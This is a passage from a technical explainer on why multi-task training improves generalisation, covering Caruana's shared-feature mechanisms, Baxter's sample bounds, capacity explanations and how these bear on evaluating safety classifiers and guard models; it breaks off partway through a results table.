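# Why training on several tasks improves generalisation, and what it does to safety classifiers

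## What multi-task training is and how its benefit is measured

Multi-task training is a machine learning method in which one model learns two or more tasks at once, and the tasks share some or all of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A task pairs a kind of input with a kind of answer, such as a film review with its sentiment, an English sentence with its German translation, or a chatbot request with a verdict on whether it is dangerous. One shared model is cheaper to maintain than ten separate ones. It also often does better on unseen data for each task than the same model trained on that task alone. It sometimes does worse, which researchers call negative transfer. Both outcomes matter to people who build classifiers that screen chatbot traffic for harmful content, since they can train such a classifier on one safety label, on many, or together with ordinary chatbot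 work.

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compares two ways of learning four tasks with the same inputs, a contrast the field still uses. The first is to train four neural networks with one output each, so nothing that one network learns can reach the others. The second is to train a single network with four outputs that share a hidden layer. According to Caruana, the second approach helps because the shared layer comes to hold features that several tasks can use.

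Current models use a deep stack of shared layers instead of a single hidden layer. These layers turn an input into a representation, the internal values that the network computes from it. Each task has its own output layer, called a head, which produces an answer from the representation. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* calls this design hard parameter sharing. In soft parameter sharing, each task has its own network, and a penalty keeps the networks' parameters close together. Hard sharing is more common. When only one task is of real interest, it is called the main task, and the tasks added to improve it are called auxiliary tasks.

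### The joint loss and one training step

Training needs a single number to lower. Each task has a loss, which grows as the model's answers on that task get worse, and the joint loss is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_K L_K(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and K for the number of tasks. The weights w are positive numbers that the engineer picks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) uses weights that add up to 1. Usually no single setting of θ is best for every task, so a higher weight on one task improves performance on that task but worsens it on others.

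Many researchers have proposed algorithms that rebalance the tasks during training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that the plain sum of the losses, combined with standard regularisation (anything in training that favours simpler solutions), matched or beat these algorithms. In translation experiments, Xin and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they tried improved on well-chosen fixed weights. So the simple formula is close to what works in practice, at least on the benchmarks these two groups used.

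In *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) add task heads to BERT, a language model already trained on plain text. They train the resulting model, MT-DNN, on the nine tasks of GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. The program splits each dataset into small batches, each from a single task, and shuffles all the batches together.

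1. The shared layers turn each review into a vector x.
2. The sentiment head multiplies x by its own matrix and converts the result into a probability for each label.
3. The program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label.
4. It computes the gradient (how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter) and moves the sentiment head and the shared layers a short step in the direction that lowers the loss.

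The other heads do not change, as *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) makes explicit. The next batch may contain sentence pairs to score for similarity, with squared error as the loss. Training on this batch updates the similarity head and, again, the shared layers.

No single step lowers the whole joint loss, but many steps together approximately do. How often a task is sampled therefore acts as its weight. If 30% of the examples come from one task, its loss has weight 0.3 in the expected total. These weights can be very uneven. In GLUE, the MNLI dataset has 393,000 training examples and RTE has 2,500, though both test whether one sentence follows from another. Training MT-DNN therefore takes nearly 160 steps on MNLI for each step on RTE.

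A language model that writes its answers needs no task-specific heads. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, cast every task as text in and text out. A prefix such as "translate English to German:" identifies the task, and for classification their model, T5, produces the label as a word. Every task uses the same loss, the error in predicting the target text, and all the model's parameters. Multi-task training then means mixing datasets, with mixing proportions replacing the loss weights. Sampling in proportion to dataset size would leave too little training on the small tasks, so Raffel and colleagues capped each dataset's size e at K. A task's sampling probability is min(e, K) divided by the sum of that quantity over all tasks. Sampling every task equally gave an average GLUE score of 76.1, while a cap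 of about 262,000 examples gave 81.7. *ExT5* (2021) applied the approach to 107 tasks and 18 million examples, with a cap of 300,000.

### The single-task baseline

A model overfits when it fits its training examples closely but fails on new ones because it has learned accidental patterns in the sample. For example, if the hostile reviews in the training set happen to mention popcorn, the model may treat the word as a sign of hostility. Generalisation is performance on examples outside the training set. When people say that multi-task training helps, they mean that it improves generalisation compared with a single-task baseline, which is the same model trained on one task alone.

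Liu and colleagues built such a baseline, with MT-DNN's architecture but without the joint training. On RTE it scored 72.0% against MT-DNN's 83.4%; on the much larger MNLI, 86.6% against 87.1%. To sum up results like these in one figure, *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of computer vision, averages the relative change over T tasks:

Δ = (1/T) Σ (Mᵢ − Bᵢ) / Bᵢ

Mᵢ is the multi-task score on task i and Bᵢ is the baseline score, with the sign reversed for measures where lower is better. On the five GLUE tasks for which Liu and colleagues give both scores, Δ is about 4%, using the first-listed measure for each task. Without RTE, it is about 1%. An average can also hide a serious loss on one task, so it should be reported with the per-task scores.

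A fair comparison between single-task and multi-task models requires, above all, that both train on the same main-task data. In Caruana's road-following experiment, the main task was to predict steering direction from a simulated road image, and eight auxiliary tasks asked for such things as the position of the road's left edge. Both kinds of network saw exactly the same images, and the multi-task network only had more labels for each. Caruana also gave the single-task approach an advantage by trying four sizes of single-task network and only one, unoptimised, size of multi-task network. The multi-task network's steering error was still 16% lower than that of the best single-task network. Language experiments can seldom be controlled this strictly, because an auxiliary task usually brings its own texts. Even when the main-task data are identical, part of a gain may then come from training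 on more text rather than from the extra labels.

The single-task and multi-task models need comparable tuning too. Xin and colleagues simulated a common shortcut, trying only three widely spaced learning rates (the size of each training step). The best result's standard deviation across different choices of the three rates was 6 to 7 times that from rerunning the best setting with new random seeds. An under-tuned baseline can therefore make multi-task training appear to help when it doesn't. Careless tuning of the multi-task model can hide a real gain. In a vision experiment in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024), only 3 of 108 combinations of learning rate and task weights beat single-task training on average. *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2017) likewise found that results varied more among multi-task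 configurations than among single-task ones. The cautious approach is to favour the baselines, as *A Study of Autoregressive Decoders for Multi-Tasking in Computer Vision* (2023) did by giving its single-task models more tuning time and compute than the multi-task model.

Results also depend on the random seed, which fixes the order of the batches and the starting values of any new parameters. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained one language model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, the accuracies had a spread of 18.2 (the paper labels this a variance, though its formula is that of a standard deviation), and two runs gave the same answer on only 72% of the items on average. On QQP, a large paraphrase dataset, the spread was 0.07. A one-point gain from a single run may therefore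 be meaningful on a large dataset but due to chance on a small one. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because each run is expensive. With smaller models, it is possible to control for all of these factors at once. *MultiTab* (2025), a study on tabular data, reports a hyperparameter search for every model, comparable model sizes and the same five seeds throughout.

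### Joint training, training in sequence, and new heads

People use "multi-task" loosely for procedures that can give different results.

In joint training, batches from all the tasks alternate, and every task shapes the shared layers from start to finish. In sequential training, the model learns one task and then goes through fine-tuning, which is further training on a new dataset. Unless the engineer adds some safeguard, nothing in the later stage preserves what the earlier stage taught. Finally, an engineer can freeze a trained model and train only a new head on its representation. The new task then cannot change the model, for better or worse. The simplest such head is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal values. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that read a language model's internal values while it is writing and flag harmful content. (A warning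 about vocabulary: "multi-step training" in Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-task Learning in Natural Language Processing*, refers to networks where one task's output feeds the next task's decoder. It does not mean training in sequence.)

MT-DNN shows why the effect of joint training should be measured separately from the effect of later fine-tuning. Its headline scores come from joint training followed by fine-tuning on each task, but Liu and colleagues also tested the model before fine-tuning. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, ordinary BERT scored 60.5, the jointly trained model 58.9, and the jointly trained and then fine-tuned model 62.5. Joint training alone therefore lowered the CoLA score, and the model beat BERT only after fine-tuning. On RTE the corresponding scores were 70.1, 79.1 and 81.4, so most of the gain came before fine-tuning.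 Raffel and colleagues found that T5 also did worse with joint training alone, scoring 67.3 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, against 71.4 with ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning after joint training raised the score to 71.0.

Caruana argued for joint training because tasks often help each other, and a task learned first gets no help from one learned later. The evidence from language models is more mixed. Weller, Seppi and Gardner (2022), in *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning*, compared training on a pair of GLUE tasks jointly with training on the supporting task first and the main task second. Joint training did better when the main task had fewer examples than the supporting task, and sequential training did better when it had more. This rule held in over 92% of the applicable cases.

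### What reliability means for a safety classifier

Safety classification is deciding whether a text is harmful, breaks a stated policy or is a refusal. A guard model is a language model trained to do this for the prompts that users send and the responses that a chatbot gives. To see how its errors are counted, suppose that one reads 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed |
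| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful prompts that the model flags: 80/100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: 80/125, or 0.64. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model flags: 45/900, or 5%. Accuracy is 93.5%, but a model that flagged nothing would still get 90%.

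F1 depends heavily on how common harmful prompts are. In traffic of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, the same classifier catches 80 harmful prompts and raises 495 false alarms. Its recall and false positive rate are unchanged, but precision falls to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24. F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of harmful prompts are therefore not comparable.

All four numbers also depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. AUC does not. It is the probability that a random harmful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But an operator still has to pick a threshold, so the most important measure in use is the detection rate at a false positive rate users will tolerate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows how much both rates can rise together. It used a Llama language model as the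 judge and varied only the wording of the prompt. Detection of malicious instructions hidden in other material ranged from 11% (with 1.4% false positives) to 93% (with 18.9%).

A reliable classifier raises few false alarms at a useful detection rate and is also accurate on out-of-distribution data, meaning texts from a different source or of a different kind than the training set. In the same paper, Llama Guard, a guard model, caught 97.4% of prompts in the plainly harmful category, which it was specifically trained on, while a probe caught 64.7% at a similar false positive rate. On jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a chatbot's safeguards), the probe led by about 31 percentage points.

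A reliable classifier should be calibrated, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. AUC does not measure calibration, since halving every score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The classifier also has to follow the stated policy. If the operator permits questions about drug doses, a guard model that flags them is wrong, regardless of its training labels.

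The remaining requirement, stability under later training, can hold while others fail. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on four families of language model. A probe trained on the base model kept a similar AUC on two models made by training the base model further, even though that training had rotated the relevant direction in the representation by up to 35°. But a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

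## Learning shared features from several tasks

The oldest explanation of why multi-task training helps is that related tasks need some of the same features. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes to produce its answer, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. The features themselves aren't labelled, so the network must learn which ones are useful from the final labels, and with few examples it often learns the wrong ones. Labels for a second task that depends on the same feature provide extra evidence about that feature.

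This evidence reaches the shared layers through the gradient. The joint loss is a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. If two tasks both improve when the network computes a feature more accurately, their gradients point in similar directions and add up. If a change only fits a chance pattern in one task's sample, the other task's gradient does not reinforce it. Caruana derived several mechanisms from this summing and built artificial problems to check that each can occur.

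### How one task's labels help another

Data amplification is an increase in the effective number of examples. Suppose a network learns to predict whether a comment is insulting and whether a moderator will remove it, and both answers depend on whether the comment shows contempt for someone. If annotators and moderators make independent mistakes, the network can average over them, and the mean of two equally noisy readings has half the error variance of either one. The second label adds little if the same person supplies both, because the mistakes coincide.

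*Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, an earlier conference paper by Caruana, describes a form of amplification that needs no noise. Suppose a website removes comments that contain a slur or a threat, and reports to the police those that contain both. When a comment has a slur, the removal label is "yes" with or without a threat, so it carries no information about threats. The police label does, because among comments with slurs it is "yes" exactly when there is a threat. For comments without slurs, only the removal label is informative about threats. A network that learns both tasks therefore gets evidence about threats from every comment, while a network that learns only removal gets it only from comments without slurs. Caruana tested networks on logical functions with this structure and found that they learned the shared feature better when trained on both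 tasks.

Attribute selection is a consequence of amplification. A network has to learn which inputs matter for a feature, and a small sample contains misleading coincidences, like the hostile film reviews that happened to mention popcorn. If the network also learns sentiment from book reviews, "dull" correlates with hostility in both samples, while "popcorn" does so in only one. The combined gradient therefore strengthens the connections from "dull" more than those from "popcorn". Caruana looked for this pattern in the connection strengths as a sign of attribute selection.

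Some features are easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from another. Sentiment labels quickly teach a network about negation, since "good" and "not good" get opposite labels. Whether one sentence follows from another also depends on negation, but in a more complicated way, and a network trained on only a few thousand sentence pairs may never learn the feature. If the same network also learns sentiment, the head for the harder task can use the negation feature in the shared layer. Caruana called this eavesdropping. In the simplest case, the auxiliary label is the feature itself, for example "does this sentence contain a negation?" In the road-following experiment, single-task networks often ignored lane markings, which are small and not always present. The auxiliary tasks about the centre line trained the network to represent them. With eavesdropping, a task can also start to overfit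 and then improve again once its head begins to use a feature that the network learned for another task.

Representation bias concerns which of several possible solutions a network learns. A spam filter might classify its training emails equally well by requests for money (solution A) or by formatting (B). A filter for text messages might use requests for money (A) or the sender's number (C). Caruana built artificial tasks with this structure, in which a network trained on either task alone was equally likely to learn each of its two solutions. Networks trained on both tasks usually learned A for both, though they had enough capacity to learn separate solutions. He then changed one task so that it always led to B. Training on the other task alone was equally likely to lead to A or C, but joint training usually led to C for that task because the summed gradient moved the shared layer away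 from A.

Caruana conjectured that solutions that serve several tasks are more likely to capture something real about the domain. He acknowledged that his experiments showed only that joint training tends to find such solutions. If both filters could rely on the same misleading shortcut, this tendency would favour the shortcut.

Data amplification, attribute selection and eavesdropping help only while the main task has too little data for the model to learn the feature from that task alone, but representation bias can affect the result even with unlimited data, as long as there are several possible solutions.

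A network can learn which tasks are related without being given that information. Caruana trained one network on 120 artificial functions of the form "if one variable exceeds ½, output a second variable, otherwise output a third", with the three variables taken from a set of six. He measured how strongly each output depended on each of the 64 hidden units. The more variables two functions had in common, the more their outputs relied on the same units. Functions with no variables in common tended slightly to use different units. So in this network, sharing a layer did not force unrelated tasks to share features.

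### Predicting pneumonia deaths

Caruana's most realistic test used hospital records that other researchers had collected without multi-task training in mind. The records covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.9% of whom died. The main task was to rank patients by risk from 30 measurements available before admission, such as age and pulse. The records also included 35 laboratory results that are usually available only after admission. A model for deciding whom to admit can't use these results as inputs, but it can learn to predict them as auxiliary tasks during training, and those outputs can be ignored afterwards.

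The single-task network had 32 hidden units, which preliminary runs suggested was close to its best size, and the multi-task network had 64. Caruana ran each network ten times and counted deaths among the patients it ranked as safest. The death rate in the safest half was 3.86% with the single-task ranking and 3.64% with the multi-task ranking, a relative reduction of 5.7%. The reduction in the safest tenth was 10.8%, but it was not statistically significant because there were so few deaths.

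He repeated the comparison with kernel regression, a method without hidden layers. It predicts a patient's risk from the outcomes of similar patients, using learned weights that set how much each measurement counts towards similarity. In the multi-task version, the same weights were used to predict both death and the laboratory results. With 100 to 800 training patients, the single-task version needed about 50% more data to match the multi-task version. The tasks share only these weights, so this is a particularly clean demonstration of attribute selection.

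The gains were larger on images from a robot's camera, where the main tasks were locating a doorknob and telling single doors from double ones. Adding eight auxiliary labels, such as the width of the doorway, cut the error on these tasks by 23.5% and 31.4% compared with the best of three sizes of single-task network. Caruana had designed this problem to demonstrate the method, so the pneumonia result is a better guide to what auxiliary tasks do when engineers have to use whatever labels exist.

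### How many examples each task needs

Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, a paper from the 1990s that appeared online much later, gives the account a mathematical form. Consider n tasks that share a representation network with W_R weights, each with its own output network of W_O weights. Let ε be the largest acceptable gap between the average error on the training data and the average true error, and δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it. Then a sufficient number of examples per task is

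m = O( (1/ε²) [ (W_O + W_R/n) ln(1/ε) + (1/n) ln(1/δ) ] )

With ε and δ fixed, this becomes O(a + b/n), where O means "up to a constant factor". The quantity a grows with W_O and is the number of examples needed to learn one task when the right representation is already known. The quantity b grows with W_R and is the number of examples needed to learn the representation, divided across the n tasks.

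Suppose that a is 200 examples and b is 10,000, with the constant set to 1:

| Tasks (n) | Examples per task (a + b/n) | Examples in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| 5 | 2,200 | 11,000 |
| 50 | 400 | 20,000 |

With 50 tasks, each task needs about a twenty-fifth as many examples as it would alone, although the total number of examples to label nearly doubles. No number of tasks can bring the requirement for each task below 200. If a were 10,000 and b were 200, training on 50 tasks would reduce the requirement only from 10,200 to 10,004. Adding tasks greatly reduces the number of examples each one needs only when most of what has to be learned is common to them.

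The result assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits and that each unit responds smoothly, so that a small change in its input cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in its output. It also assumes that every task supplies m independent examples and that the shared network stays the same size as tasks are added. The guarantee covers only the gap between training error and true error, averaged over the tasks. If no single representation suits all the tasks, the training error stays high, and so does the true error, even when the gap is small.

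A small experiment in the same paper illustrates the theory. Baxter trained networks on functions of ten binary digits whose value depends only on how many digits are 1, using inputs with one to four 1s. As the number of tasks rose, the networks needed fewer examples per task. A network trained on a single function with 131 examples generalised perfectly, but its representation did not distinguish inputs with two, three and four 1s, because that function didn't require it. With 13 functions and 31 examples of each, the representation separated all four groups. A network can therefore learn one task perfectly through features that are of little use for the next task.

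*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), a longer treatment first published in 2000, adds a nearly matching lower bound. For some sets of tasks, a learner restricted to networks whose units have only two output values cannot learn from substantially fewer examples. Baxter also shows that features learned from enough tasks will probably suit new tasks from the same source, which then need only about *a* examples each. The theory requires a number of training tasks proportional to W_R, but this seems far more than necessary. In one experiment, features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned from 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify some 2,600 others.

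Caruana thought the theory had little bearing on practice. Baxter's upper bound never rises as tasks are added, yet Caruana could construct problems in which more tasks made performance worse. Because the bound is loose, actual error can rise a long way while staying under it, so an engineer cannot rely on it to show that an extra task won't hurt performance. Caruana also usually found that the best size for the shared layer grew with the number of tasks. If W_R has to grow in proportion to n, then b/n stays constant and the predicted saving disappears. The theory leaves out the training procedure, and Caruana found that stopping training at the wrong time often turned a benefit into a loss.

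### Counting the parameters that tasks share

Counting weights also gives unrealistic data requirements for modern networks. With nine tasks, 100 million shared weights and all constants set to 1, the formula requires over 11 million examples per task, thousands of times as many as RTE has. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, 2025) instead counts the trained numbers needed to specify a good model.

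For a single task, they start from earlier work on intrinsic dimension. Instead of adjusting all D weights of a network separately, training adjusts a short list w of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ holds the random starting weights and P is a fixed random matrix that expands d numbers into D. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the model reaches 90% of the accuracy achieved by ordinary training.

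For several tasks, Zakerinia and colleagues replace the random matrix with k learned basis elements u₁ to u_k, each a full-length list of D weights. The model for task j is a combination of them:

θⱼ = θ₀ + αⱼ₁u₁ + αⱼ₂u₂ + … + αⱼₖuₖ

All tasks use the same basis elements, and only the k coefficients α differ from task to task. Each basis element is a random expansion of l trained numbers. The shared part therefore has lk trained numbers, and the coefficients for n tasks add nk more, which makes lk/n + k per task. The amortized intrinsic dimension is the smallest such value that reaches the 90% target. It has the same form as Baxter's a + b/n, with k in place of a and lk in place of b.

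In one benchmark, the researchers trained networks of 21,840 weights on 30 versions of a handwritten-digit task with shuffled pixels. Separate training needed 400 numbers per task. Joint training needed 950 numbers for all 30 models, or about 32 per task. Of these, 650 described ten basis elements of 65 numbers each, and 300 were coefficients, ten for each task. The table lists this and other results from the same work, with the guaranteed errors explained below.

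| Benchmark | Tasks | Numbers per task, separate | Numbers per task, joint | Guaranteed error, separate | Guaranteed error, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, shuffled pixels | 30 | 400 | 32 | 0.612 | 0.230 |
| Digits, permuted labels | 30 | 300 | 167 | 0.576 | 0.404 |
| Products (text as vectors) | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.332 | 0.222 |
| Folktables (tabular data) | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.566 | 0.394 |
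| Split-CIFAR100 (photographs) | 100 | 1,500 | 36 | 0.994 | 0.869 |

Joint training needed fewer numbers per task in all eight combinations of dataset and network that the researchers tried. On the digit benchmarks, each task also needed fewer numbers as they increased the number of tasks from 10 to 100. The construction does not guarantee a saving. If the n tasks were completely unrelated, each would probably need its own basis element, and the count per task would be the single-task dimension plus n. If the tasks were identical, it would be the single-task dimension divided by n, plus 1.

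The saving was smallest on the benchmark with permuted labels, where the best configuration had 50 basis elements for 30 tasks, even though tasks that only attach different labels to the same digits should share most of their useful features. The method shares directions in weight space rather than a hidden layer, so a modest saving by this count is weak evidence that tasks have few features in common.

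The generalisation bound follows from how briefly one can write the models down. Let B be the number of bits needed to record the basis elements and all the coefficients. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, the average error over the n tasks satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2mn) ]

To see why sharing helps, suppose every number takes 4 bits and δ is 0.05. The 950 numbers for the shuffled digits take 3,800 bits, and the 30 tasks have 60,000 examples in total, so the square root is 0.15. A single-task model with 400 numbers takes 1,600 bits but has only 2,000 examples, so the square root is 0.53. Zakerinia and colleagues used a more elaborate code, rounding the numbers to a short list of values and encoding all the tasks together. For Folktables, the coefficients took 1,124 bits this way, compared with 2,591 when each task was encoded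 separately.

All the guaranteed errors are below 1, which makes the bounds "non-vacuous", unlike earlier ones for deep multi-task networks. Some are still weak, such as the single-task guarantee of 0.566 on Folktables, which is worse than guessing because the questions are yes-or-no. The joint guarantee of 0.394 is better than guessing. The guarantees apply only to networks built in this compressed form. They show that accurate models for related tasks can share most of their description, but not whether ordinary joint training finds such models. None of the benchmarks involves training a language model.

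The basis elements also helped with new tasks, as Baxter's theory suggests. When the researchers trained on a further task using the existing basis plus some random directions, the guaranteed error was lower on every benchmark than when learning from scratch. It fell from 0.604 to 0.151 on shuffled digits and from 0.261 to 0.161 on Products.

### What the account predicts

If shared features explain the benefit of training on several tasks, the benefit should depend on how related the tasks are. It is hard to define "related" without first seeing which tasks help. Correlation between the labels is a poor guide. Caruana trained a network to compute a function of A + B from coded versions of the numbers A and B, with 50 training examples. A similar function of A − B was almost uncorrelated with the target, and adding it as an input made no difference. Using it as an auxiliary output lowered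 the error from 0.0648 to 0.0631, a small but statistically significant gain over 50 trials. It helped because both functions require the network to decode A and B. On this account, relatedness depends on whether two tasks need the same intermediate steps, and Caruana doubted that anyone would find a theory that reliably predicts this in advance.

The benefit should also be largest when the main task has little data, since a network can learn the features from a large dataset alone. In MT-DNN, joint training helped far more on RTE than on the much larger MNLI, but this is weak support because anything that limits overfitting would also help most on small datasets. Hard tasks should gain more than easy ones for a similar reason. When Caruana trained a network to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres, joint training reduced the error by 10.9% at 8 metres and 9.7%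 at 4 metres, with no significant change at 1 metre.

If auxiliary labels help because they carry information about the inputs, shuffling them at random among the training examples should remove the benefit. If the benefit remained, it would have to come from something else, such as the extra tasks using up some of the model's capacity.

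## The reduced-capacity explanation and its tests

A network overfits only when it has spare capacity. Effective capacity is the range of functions that a model can fit under its training procedure, and it can be much smaller than you would expect from the number of parameters. A common explanation for why multi-task training improves generalisation is that the extra tasks reduce effective capacity. This explanation has two versions, "crowding" and "forced sharing" (not standard terms), which make different predictions.

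According to the reduced-capacity explanation, extra tasks use part of the network and leave less of it for overfitting the main task. Suppose a network with 100 hidden units learns to detect insults from 500 comments, and 40 units would be enough. The other 60 can memorise comments that annotators labelled wrongly. If the network must also identify the language of each comment, that task uses some of the spare units. If this explanation is right, any task that uses as many units should help as much, whatever its subject.

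The forced-sharing claim is that a shortage of units makes the network compute features that several tasks can use. A unit that responds to contempt helps both to detect insults and to predict which comments a moderator will remove, while a unit that memorises one mislabelled comment helps with only one of those tasks. When units are scarce, training lowers the joint loss more by using them to detect contempt than to memorise single comments. The shortage helps only if the tasks have features in common. Otherwise it makes the network worse at both. Forced sharing is a special case of the shared-features account that also requires capacity to be scarce. The mechanisms that Caruana derived from summed gradients do not have that requirement.

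### Capacity as the ability to fit random labels

Rademacher complexity measures the capacity of a set of functions by how well it can fit labels that have no pattern. Take n texts and flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Find the function in the set that agrees best with these labels, then repeat with new coin flips and average the agreement. In symbols, as in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019),

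R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

where F is the set of functions, σᵢ is the coin flip for text i, and each output f(xᵢ) lies between −1 and 1. A network that can memorise any labelling of the n texts has a complexity of 1. A set with only one function has a complexity of 0, because its agreements and disagreements with the coin cancel out on average. A model that must give every text the same label can at least choose the more common one, which gives 0.375 for 4 texts and about 0.08 for 100.

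The measure is useful because it limits the gap between training loss and true loss. A standard result, which *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) restates, is that for losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + 2R + √[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ]

With 100 texts and δ = 0.05, the gap for the same-label model is guaranteed to be at most 0.30. The bound for the network that can memorise anything is above 2, which is too large to guarantee anything. *Multi-Task Learning Using Neighborhood Kernels* (2017) applies this idea by adding a penalty derived from Rademacher complexity to the training objective.

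The two capacity claims differ in what the network loses. If crowding is right, any auxiliary task makes the network worse at fitting random main-task labels, and this loss improves generalisation. If forced sharing is right, the network becomes worse at fitting random labels but stays good at fitting labels that depend on features the tasks have in common. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* describes an extreme case, where earlier tasks have already fixed the representation and a new task trains only a linear head. The complexity for the new task is then only that of the head, which is low and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In joint training the shared layers can still change to suit the main task, so adding tasks does not necessarily reduce complexity.

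### What each claim predicts

One could test crowding directly by randomising the main-task labels and checking whether auxiliary tasks make them harder to memorise. The experiments below test it less directly, by changing the auxiliary labels or the size of a network and measuring how the gain on unseen data changes.

| Change | If crowding explains the gain | If forced sharing explains it | If sharing needs no shortage |
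| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle the auxiliary labels | The gain remains | The gain disappears | The gain disappears |
| Shrink the single-task network | It catches up with the multi-task network | It does not catch up | It does not catch up |
| Widen the shared network | The gain shrinks | The gain shrinks | The gain remains |

No single test is enough, because widening the network cannot distinguish crowding from forced sharing, both of which depend on scarce capacity, and shuffling cannot show whether sharing depends on scarce capacity at all.

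### Shuffled labels and different network sizes

Caruana listed several ways in which extra outputs might help without carrying any useful information. Unrelated tasks could add noise to the gradient, which sometimes improves generalisation. Extra outputs could in effect raise the learning rate of the first layer, or the tasks could use up capacity. He tested these possibilities together by shuffling the auxiliary labels, which leaves the number of outputs and the distribution of each label unchanged. On the road-following, door and pneumonia problems, shuffling reduced the multi-task networks' performance to about that of the single-task ones. He gives no figures for this test, so it is unclear how close the match was.

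Caruana acknowledged that the test does not completely rule out the reduced-capacity explanation, because shuffled tasks can still use capacity. If they used exactly as much as the real tasks, the loss of the benefit would be strong evidence against this explanation, but nothing ensures that the amounts match. A network can only learn shuffled labels by memorising them one at a time, which might use so much capacity that the main task suffers. If training stops early, the network might instead learn little more than the average label, which uses almost no capacity.

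This is why he also compared the multi-task networks with single-task networks of several sizes, as in the steering experiment. For locating doorknobs, single-task networks with 6, 24 and 96 units had errors of 0.085, 0.082 and 0.081. A multi-task network with 120 units had an error of 0.062. Since a sixteenfold change in size made almost no difference to the single-task error, a slightly better choice of size seems unlikely to close the gap.

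Caruana also trained multi-task networks larger than all the single-task networks combined, and they still did better. In the pneumonia problem, preliminary runs suggested that the multi-task network would improve somewhat with as many as 512 hidden units, sixteen times as many as the single-task network had. These results are also evidence against forced sharing, because such large networks had room to learn the tasks separately.

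Caruana and de Sa (1996), in *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, report a similar control for the problem in which learning a function of A − B helped a network to learn one of A + B. All three designs (the plain network and those with the A − B value as an extra input or an extra output) did better with more hidden units. Since extra capacity helped the main task, the extra output cannot have helped by taking capacity away. The benefit of the extra output also grew with network size, and Caruana and de Sa reported the results for 16 units to be fair to the other two designs.

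In a follow-up experiment on the same function, the plain network performed best with about 256 hidden units. A network of that size has more than 5,000 weights, and the training set had only 50 examples. It generalised because training stopped when the error on separate data began to rise, and such early stopping limits what even a large network can fit.

### Semantic tagging with recurrent networks

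Caruana's problems were small, and he designed several of them to show the benefit. Martinez-Alonso and Plank (2016), in *When is multitask learning effective?*, studied language tasks created by others and got much less favourable results. Their model was a tagger, which labels every word in a sentence. It used a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, with three shared layers of 100 hidden units and a separate head for each task. Each training step used a randomly chosen task and a random example from it.

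The five main tasks concerned meaning. Frame prediction involved identifying words that evoke a type of situation, such as arson, and labelling them using a set of 707 labels. The supersense task assigned broad word senses such as "person" or "change", and the trait task used the same sentences but merged those senses into broader classes such as "animate". The other two tasks were finding names and marking expressions of opinion. The auxiliary tasks were predicting parts of speech, grammatical relations, the division of sentences into phrases, and roughly how common each word was in the main task's training data.

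Each main task had a single-task baseline and 22 systems, with up to two auxiliary tasks attached at different layers. The scores are F1, from 0 to 100, and exclude the label for words that belong to no category. The last column comes from the widening experiment described below.

| Main task | Labels | Sentences | Baseline F1 | Best system's change | Systems above baseline | Above baseline after widening |
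| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frames | 707 | 5,900 | 38.93 | −8.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinions | 9 | 1,700 | 28.26 | +0.96 | 2 | 2 |
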